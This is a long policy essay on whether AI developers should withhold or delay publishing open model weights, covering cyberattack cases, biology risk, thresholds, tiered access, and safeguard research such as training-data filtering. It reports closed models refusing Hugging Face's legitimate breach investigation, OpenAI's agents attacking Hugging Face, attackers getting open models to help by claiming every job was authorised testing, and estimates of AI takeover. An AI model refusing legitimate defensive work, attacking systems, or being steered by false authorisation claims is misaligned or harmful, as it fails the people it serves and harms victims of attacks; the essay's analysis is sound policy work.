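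In hacking, there is now some practical evidence on both sides. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to reconstruct the attack. They refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to process more than 17,000 log events, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Being able to do this is a real advantage of open weights, although closed developers could provide much of the same benefit by giving verified defenders less restricted versions of their models.

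Attackers have also become better at using such models. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a hacker whose AI agent chose targets and tried exploits by itself. All of the agent's attacks failed, but three of the hacker's manual attacks succeeded. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that in August and September, Chinese-speaking attackers used models from Z.AI and DeepSeek against at least 19 organisations and got into, or took data from, ten of them. The attackers told the models that every job was authorised security testing, and neither company's models refused.

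A larger campaign followed in October. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, mostly using a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of them. It told reporters that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence.

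The three cases involved different attackers and targets, so they are not a controlled measurement of progress, but they suggest that open models currently mainly save attackers labour. Investigators of the August and September attacks concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity, since the flaws were familiar. One person or a small team had apparently tried to break into 19 organisations within two weeks. It is unclear from the press reports whether the attackers ran downloaded weights or used the developers' own online services. A norm against publishing weights would not have stopped attackers who used an online service, but the developers could have screened their requests.

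For biology, the evidence comes from tests of what models know and can do, and there is no known attack to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on such safeguards. Defence is also slower in biology than in software, which is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects biology to favour attackers. On this evidence, the case for withholding a model is stronger in biology than in hacking, although hacking has produced nearly all the incidents so far.

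### Lambert's and Greenblatt's arguments

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, responded to the alarm over Claude Mythos by pointing to earlier false alarms and the cost of running large models. In July, he went further in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* and argued that publishing Mythos itself at that point would have done relatively minor harm.

The argument about cost has some support. By August, researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had found no attacks that used Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. But The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* also reports that they found Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI, often with cheaper DeepSeek models. A large model's high running costs do not stop hackers from using a smaller one that is good enough, and they are less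 of an obstacle to a government.

Past false alarms are weaker evidence. Lambert himself writes in Interconnects that the disinformation people feared from early models was limited by other factors. That is little evidence about a model that can break into computers or help design a virus. But the false alarms show that people have been bad at predicting when a capability would become dangerous, which is a reason to test models before deciding whether to release them.

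Lambert expects stronger models to carry more risk, and he thinks it is much safer if people can use the best models only through controlled services for several months before similar open models appear. His position on open release therefore depends on that gap, which he estimates K3 cut from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts a much higher estimate of the harm and still doubts that people should campaign against release. In 2025 he considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that they would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, meaning on average over everything that might happen. In most years there would be no such attack, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic. Covid-19 killed about 30 million people by his figure, so raising the yearly chance of a similar pandemic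 by 0.1 percentage points would mean:

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

He thought the increase would be somewhat larger than that, and that much of the risk came from rare but very deadly events. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights would be as large.

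Greenblatt weighed these deaths against what he considers a much greater danger, that people will lose control of far more capable AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. With a world population of eight billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open models reduced this total by one part in 16,000, they would prevent as many deaths as he expected them to cause in a year. He thought they might do this by letting outside researchers study powerful models and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

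The conclusion depends almost entirely on those last estimates. Someone who thinks a takeover unlikely, or who doubts that open weights help prevent one, would want to withhold the model. One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones. Greenblatt conceded that the benefit would be much lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He did not advocate releasing such models, and thought a company that did so would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. He expected to oppose release once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

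### One developer can be enough

Suppose that ten developers can build a dangerous model, that each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it in a given year, and that each decides independently. The chance that none of them publishes is the chance that one holds back, multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

There is therefore a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes, although every developer is very likely to show restraint. With three developers, the chance that nobody publishes rises to 73 per cent. Other invented cases show what matters most:

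| Developers able to build the model | Chance that nobody publishes within a year |
|---|---|
| Ten, each with a 10% chance of publishing | 35% |
| Three, each with a 10% chance | 73% |
| Ten, each with a 3% chance | 74% |
| Nine with a 1% chance and one with a 60% chance | 37% |
| Seven bound by a single government decision, with a 10% chance of approval, and three acting alone at 10% each | 66% |

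One developer willing to release a dangerous model can undo nearly all the benefit of nine others' restraint. Frédéric Joliot's refusal in 1939 to withhold his papers on nuclear fission had the same effect on the plan to keep such research unpublished. A government that decides for several companies can make a release much less likely, provided it usually decides against release.

Developers do not decide independently whether to release their models' weights. The weekend after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, although it had usually kept its largest models for its own cloud service. Alibaba may have planned this already, but a release by one company gives its competitors a reason to follow. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes an earlier example in which DeepSeek and Alibaba published models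 of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable safety tests. If developers copy each other in this way, a norm that had held for years could collapse within a month.

The number of developers that can reach any fixed level of danger also keeps growing, even though the group at the frontier may stay small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which few organisations can pay. But catching up is cheaper than going first. Moonshot reported that K3 turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. After two improvements of that size, a training run that once cost $300 million would cost about $48 million.

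The best reply to this arithmetic is that a norm can be useful without holding forever. If each developer's chance of releasing a dangerous model stayed at 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one release would reach 50 per cent in about eight months with ten developers and in a little over two years with three. The extra time could help a great deal if people used it to prepare. A developer that holds back only if everyone else does gives up this benefit as soon as one competitor refuses.

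### What followers gain by publishing

A company that is behind has more reason to publish its models than one that is ahead. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), explains that outside developers improve a published model and build products around it, so its maker doesn't have to do all of that work alone. Moonshot first published weights to get noticed, and Lambert thinks other Chinese laboratories had similar reasons, including needing feedback from the San Francisco Bay Area.

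Publishing a model openly also hurts the leading laboratories. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has argued that open models slow down the AI industry. Lambert partly agrees, reasoning that cheap open models cut the profits of closed laboratories, which then have less to invest in the next model. Laboratories that are behind may welcome that. Chip makers and cloud companies also gain from open models, and many of them signed the July letter against restrictions.

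Most of the possible harm falls on people other than the developer. If criminals use a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer the loss, and it is unclear who would be legally responsible if someone else had modified the model. Releasing a dangerous model can therefore make commercial sense for a company even when it is bad for everyone else.

These incentives still leave room for some restraint. In August, Z.AI announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI employees, report that selected security partners evaluated the model first, then access was widened, and the weights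 were published last. Defenders could not have done much in two weeks, and Z.AI lost little by waiting, since a company that delays briefly keeps nearly everything it gains from publishing. But a Chinese follower publicly accepted that dangerous abilities were a reason to wait.

### Who would hold the power

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access gives a few companies and American agencies control over a technology that everyone will depend on. Its article on Mythos points out that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic after a public clash with the company over military uses of its models. Officials may have acted purely for safety, but a government that can block dangerous models can also use that power to punish an uncooperative company.

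The article also argues that restriction distracts governments from strengthening their defences. While officials concentrated on access to Mythos, the Trump administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks. This is a good criticism of the government's priorities, but a much weaker criticism of a norm. A norm need not compete with security spending, because it costs a government little if developers decline to publish a few models.

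The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. Supporters of a norm can reply that it would cover only the most dangerous models, and that publishing a model spreads power less widely than it seems, since few people own the hardware to run one like K3. But a customer who can choose among many hosts is still in a stronger position than one who depends on a single company. A temporary restriction is easier to defend than a permanent one. A voluntary norm would also give officials less leverage than a licensing law would, though nobody could compel a company that refused to follow it.

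Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had called the choice between regulation that concentrates power and wide distribution through open models a false one. He may be right in principle, but many people do not regard his company, Anthropic, as a neutral judge. When Anthropic declined to sign the July letter, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depended on. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but said this had "never been my goal", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

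A commercial interest makes a warning less persuasive, even when the warning is true. Physicists distrusted Leo Szilard partly because of his patents, yet he was right about the chain reaction. Companies on both sides have the same problem. Lambert observes that developers have reason to exaggerate what their models can do, and that their competitors have reason to exaggerate the risks. The biologists of 1974 were more credible because they were asking to stop their own experiments, whereas a closed developer that asks others not to publish gives up nothing comparable.

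### Openness without a recognised disaster

Campaigners are also asking AI developers to give up the custom of open release, which now has powerful defenders. In July, the same week that Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. Lambert could not recall a senior Chinese leader speaking publicly on the subject before. Xi presented openness as a fairer alternative to closed American models, so a request for restraint looks like a request to accept American dominance. The American government, meanwhile, has exempted open-weight models from its testing programme.

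Defenders of openness can also say that nothing terrible has happened. A week after K3's launch, Semafor judged that Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage, and argued that banning them would be futile and preparing would be better. The attacks reported since make that judgement look optimistic, but they have not changed the debate much. Most were espionage or theft that exploited familiar weaknesses, nobody is known to have died, and the public blames the hackers more than the model.

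A few people have changed their behaviour. Vapor Panda directed its DeepSeek model with ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. ARTEX's author withdrew the code in October because criminals and spies were misusing it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies, including a commercial edition, are still circulating. The author evidently felt some responsibility for how others used the program, but withdrew the code too late to control that use.

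Özcan and colleagues warn that one major misuse could quickly turn public opinion against open models altogether. A disaster might therefore produce a norm, though probably a cruder one than anybody would design in advance. A disaster is not necessary, since biologists paused recombinant DNA work and warned against mirror bacteria before either had hurt anyone. In both cases, though, respected specialists largely agreed about the danger and little money was at stake.

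Campaigners who do not want to wait have to decide how early to object. Some would oppose even mildly dangerous releases, to set a precedent for later ones. Greenblatt is unconvinced, because this means fighting a popular cause over models that may do little harm. Critics of restriction still cite OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2, which supports his caution. But people who give a specific warning before a disaster have more credibility afterwards.

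People might also not recognise that an open model caused a disaster. Investigators may find no trace of which model an attacker used, and the developer will not know either. Researchers discovered the hacker whose autonomous attacks all failed, but only because his AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed his records. A more careful attacker might leave no such evidence, and the developer could keep saying that nobody had shown its model to be dangerous.

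## What would keep a norm in place

The restraints that lasted in nuclear policy, biology and cybersecurity had practical supports. Inspectors could weigh plutonium, American funders could take back grants, and software vendors knew they had 90 days before a flaw became public. A norm on publishing model weights would need supports too, but some of the old ones work much less well for a file that anyone can copy.

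### Where to draw the line

Developers have to know which models the norm covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds are hard to set because they divide models sharply while most risks rise gradually, and because regulators can only use what they can measure.

| What the rule measures | Advantage | How a developer could stay under it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | The developer can estimate it in advance | Build on an existing model, or let the finished model compute for longer |
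| Cost of training | Small developers are exempt | Leave out some expenses |
| Number of parameters | Anyone can count them after release | Train a smaller model on more data |
| Rank among current models | The line moves with the field | Wait for competitors to catch up |
| Dangerous ability | It measures what matters | Test the model half-heartedly |

Most existing rules set a threshold based on the computation used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways Pistillo and Villalobos identified to get around such a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing one, or have the finished model do more computing on each question. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

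Training methods also improve, so developers can reach the same ability with less computing each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly, guided by capability tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes raising the threshold over time, so that it covers only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold suits a rule about the frontier, but a norm on release would need a falling one, because a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus doesn't become safe to publish when better models exist. A falling threshold would eventually cover many harmless models as well.

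Specialised models are a problem for any threshold based on size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens. The usual estimate of training computation gives:

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

This is about 1/1,800 of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, yet someone could misuse protein models to help design a new pathogen.

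A rule could instead require open models to stay some distance behind the best closed ones. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, according to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers. The commentary warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls. Such a rule would also allow the release of more dangerous models as the frontier advances.

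Capability tests fit the purpose best, but a developer that wants to release its model has little reason to test it thoroughly. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it adversarially before release. They warn that without common tests, developers could pass with superficial safeguards. Interconnects forecast that the American government would ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Naming reference models makes the line easier to explain, but officials would still have to decide which abilities to compare.

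It is probably best to use computation only to select models for testing, as *Beyond Training* recommends, and to base decisions about release on the test results. Models trained on dangerous biological data would need testing whatever their size.

### Release in tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing thresholds set duties for developers but hardly address who may obtain a capability. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access to fill this gap, with most models staying open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can't obtain the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may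 be too dangerous for any open tier.

One proposal is for government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long. A developer might have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

The weak point is the download for approved researchers, since LLaMA leaked within about a week of being shared this way. Developers could put a different watermark (a hidden identifying mark) in each researcher's copy to trace leaks to their source. That would deter careless or disloyal researchers but would not recover leaked weights. For the most dangerous models, the sandbox is safer, although it rules out some research. Developers would also have to pay to run it, and Özcan and colleagues think those committed to openness should be prepared to do so.

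### What a delay can achieve

A norm of delay asks developers to give up much less than a ban does. Suppose that a closed model finds a large number of software flaws, and that its developer gives defenders access at once. Suppose also that they fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. The share still unfixed is then:

0.5^(months ÷ 3)

An open model matches the closed model after five months, which is within the British AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months. If the open model's developer releases it immediately, attackers can look for the 31 per cent of flaws that remain. If the developer waits another six months, about 8 per cent remain.

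These figures are invented, and real defenders may be much slower. By early November, defenders were known to have patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. If they took a year to fix half the flaws, 75 per cent would remain after five months and 53 per cent after eleven. The six-month wait lets them fix between a fifth and a quarter of the original flaws at either speed, but at the slower speed more than half would still be open to attackers. Paying for more maintainers could therefore matter as much as a longer delay.

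How much a delay helps also depends on competitors. If another developer publishes a similar model in the sixth month, waiting until the eleventh gives defenders only one extra month. Very short delays also do little. At the faster rate of repair, defenders would fix about a tenth of the flaws remaining at the time during the two weeks that Z.AI held back GLM-5.3.

A delay of a few months helps much less in biology, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects defence to take years. If it took three years, a six-month delay would cover a sixth of that time. Some defences are closer, such as the American policy on screening DNA orders, which takes full effect in October 2027. But that policy leaves many buyers out, so its start would be a poor reason to publish a dangerous model the following month. It makes more sense to tie the release of such models to a working defence than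 to a date.

Developers could offer partial access while people wait. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that part runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. This is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

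### How durable safeguards have become

If safeguards survived retraining, developers could publish many models they would otherwise have to withhold. The most promising work prevents a model from learning dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about risky biology from training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked whether each flagged document was harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to risky biology, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

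The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter costs under $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable data and the skill to use it. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding that data would be.

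Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein models of five sizes by removing viral proteins from the training data. The filter reduced ability with viruses more in larger models. Between the smallest model and the largest, the filtered version improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Restoring the lost ability also took more computing in larger models, but cost at most about $80 even for the largest. The researchers call safeguards for open-weight models an unsolved problem.

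Filtering removes material from the training data but does not train the model against it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a step that, at intervals during training, made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The study used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo the protection, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from 3-fold in the smallest to 20-fold in the largest. But 2 million tokens is only about twenty books' worth of text, and the model also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

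Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took a different approach that could make restraint easier. They built a language model with a general core and small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. During training, text on each subject always updated that subject's module and only sometimes the core. Deleting a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject, about as effectively as filtering the subject out of the training data. One training run produced the equivalent of five differently filtered models, using a fifth of the computing.

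The method also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete, which matters because nobody can label every document on the internet. When only half of the training data was labelled, the method left models with the equivalent of 60 per cent of the training on the subjects they were not meant to learn, while filtering left them with 85 per cent.

A developer could use this method to sell the full model to approved customers and publish a version without the dangerous modules. It would then give up much less than if it had to publish everything or nothing. But Roland and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 5 billion parameters, against an attacker with about half a million tokens of text. They don't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

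Hacking is the hardest case for all these methods, because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score on the company's own hacking test by less than ten points. For now, a norm that only required "durable" safeguards would be too easy to satisfy. It would have to specify the minimum data, computing and skill an attacker would need to overcome them.

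Rivals can at least share research on better safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

### Who could make a breach expensive

Everyone can see when a company has published a model's weights, so the difficulty is in penalising the company for it. Several kinds of organisation could help do this.

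| Who | What they could do | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms | Require test results, and remove models that fail | File-sharing networks and foreign sites |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to run a model | Private servers, and small models on personal computers |
| Chip suppliers | Cut off developers that break the rules | Models already trained |
| Research funders | Make grants depend on safe release | Privately funded developers |
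| Insurers | Charge more for untested releases, or refuse cover | Developers that go without insurance |
| Courts | Award damages or order a company to comply | Foreign companies and anonymous copies |

Hosting platforms could act fastest. Most people download models from a few well-known sites, and removing a model from those sites would stop many casual users from getting it. But Hugging Face alone listed more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, and Casper and colleagues report that such platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Someone can also modify a banned model and upload it under a new name. Researchers have begun to use weights alone to trace how models were derived from one another, which could help platforms recognise modified versions of a banned model.

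Few people can run very large models at home, so cloud companies have more power over those models than over small ones. The Manhattan Institute notes that hosts of open models range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, so a refusal to host a model would work only if nearly all of them refused. Such a refusal would not affect the smallest models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open models already run on personal devices.

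Chips are the United States' main leverage over Chinese developers, since a company that loses its supply may have to postpone its next model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. The United States already restricts chips to slow China down, and a Chinese company that expects the same restrictions whether or not it releases dangerous models has no reason to withhold them. Chip controls could therefore support a norm only if developers that followed it could buy more chips, and American officials worried about China's progress would be reluctant to agree to that.

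Funders have little influence over Moonshot or Meta, but they do have influence over the universities and non-profit laboratories that build many biological models. Conditions on funding could cover some of the small specialised models that computing thresholds miss. The National Institutes of Health used such conditions to enforce its rules on recombinant DNA.

Insurers would need to estimate how likely a release is to cause harm and how large the claims would be, but they have almost no past cases to go by. Lawsuits over harm would also be difficult, because a victim would have to show which model an attacker used and why its developer was at fault. Suing a developer for skipping a required test is simpler. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), one version of a Massachusetts bill required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with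 public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Such a law works best if the first test comes before the weights are public.

### What developers and users could get in return

Access to the best closed models is the most obvious thing to offer people who would lose open ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can study and modify open models more freely. Structured access could replace some of that freedom if it let researchers fine-tune a model and examine its workings. But a government can cut off access to a service, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June. Foreign users would want guarantees against that before they gave up downloadable models.

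Defenders could get early use of powerful models, as members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that this arrangement, which gave a selected group exclusive access, could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. Opening membership to more defenders would weaken that objection and protect more systems.

Antitrust law could also hinder the norm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that agreements between laboratories to slow development could count as agreements to restrict output. Competitors who agreed not to publish weights could face the same charge, and closed laboratories would profit from such an agreement because open models force down their prices. In December 2024, the American government withdrew its general guidance on collaboration between competitors.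 A public consultation on new guidance closed in May 2026 without producing a replacement.

A law could protect such cooperation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill that would do so for legitimate work on AI security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big companies' request for an exemption a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption, but much less so for an agreement on safety tests that a public body supervises and any developer can join.

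The Manhattan Institute proposes an exchange in which laboratories would earn the exemption by regularly publishing tested open-weight models. Companies could then plan around American open models, and competition between hosts would keep prices low. The Institute concedes that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the laboratories' best products not to reveal their secrets. It thinks that such models exist, but only in a narrow range.

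The exchange would make a norm easier for users to accept, because they could use other models that had been tested in place of one that its developer withheld. Moonshot and DeepSeek would gain nothing from it, since they don't need protection from American antitrust law and would face new competition. The schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model on time, so the law would have to let a laboratory miss a release without losing its protection.

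### When a disaster helps

Shocks have strengthened several of the earlier norms. India's nuclear test in 1974, for example, led to stronger controls on nuclear exports. Investigators could tell where the plutonium had come from, a list of controlled exports was already being prepared, and the few suppliers drew up new guidelines without rushing.

When the United States halted dangerous pathogen research in May 2025, scientists and officials still disagreed about which experiments were too dangerous. The suspension affected research on tuberculosis, and the full policy took another 14 months.

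A disaster involving an open-weight model would probably lead to something more like the second case, because governments have not agreed on a threshold. If the model were Chinese, many in Congress would want to ban Chinese models, whatever their abilities. Watermarks in the weights could help investigators identify the model if they recovered a copy and the attackers had not removed the mark.

A shock can also move opinion in an unexpected direction. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, according to Holland & Knight. In September Amodei cited the incident when he called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed him the same day. The incident strengthened the case for limits on building powerful models, but also the case for open weights, because Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to investigate.

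People who want a norm have good reason to settle its threshold, tests and exceptions before anything goes wrong, because governments under pressure tend to use whatever rule is already available. A narrow rule would be better than a ban on all open models.

### The supports each form needs

The four forms of the norm depend on different supports.

| Form of the norm | What it needs most | What is missing |
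|---|---|---|
| Never publish above a threshold | A shared line on dangerous abilities, power over every capable developer, and compensation for those that hold back | An agreed line, and American legal power over open releases |
| Test before release | Common tests that include retraining, outside evaluators with early access, and someone able to block a model that fails | Standard tests, and an American testing programme that covers open weights |
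| Delay release | A known end date, early access for defenders, and competitors that also wait | Enough people to repair software, and defences in biology |
| Publish only with durable safeguards | A measure of how much effort an attacker would need, and methods that work in the largest models | Safeguards that cost more than a few hundred dollars to undo |

A ban depends most on chips, cloud companies and law, because a single defector can defeat it. A delay can rely more on reputation, because a developer that waits keeps most of what it would gain by publishing. Testing supports the other three forms, because evaluators have to establish whether a model is over the threshold, whether defenders need more time, and whether its safeguards survive retraining. Evaluators need access to the model before its public release for this testing to be useful.
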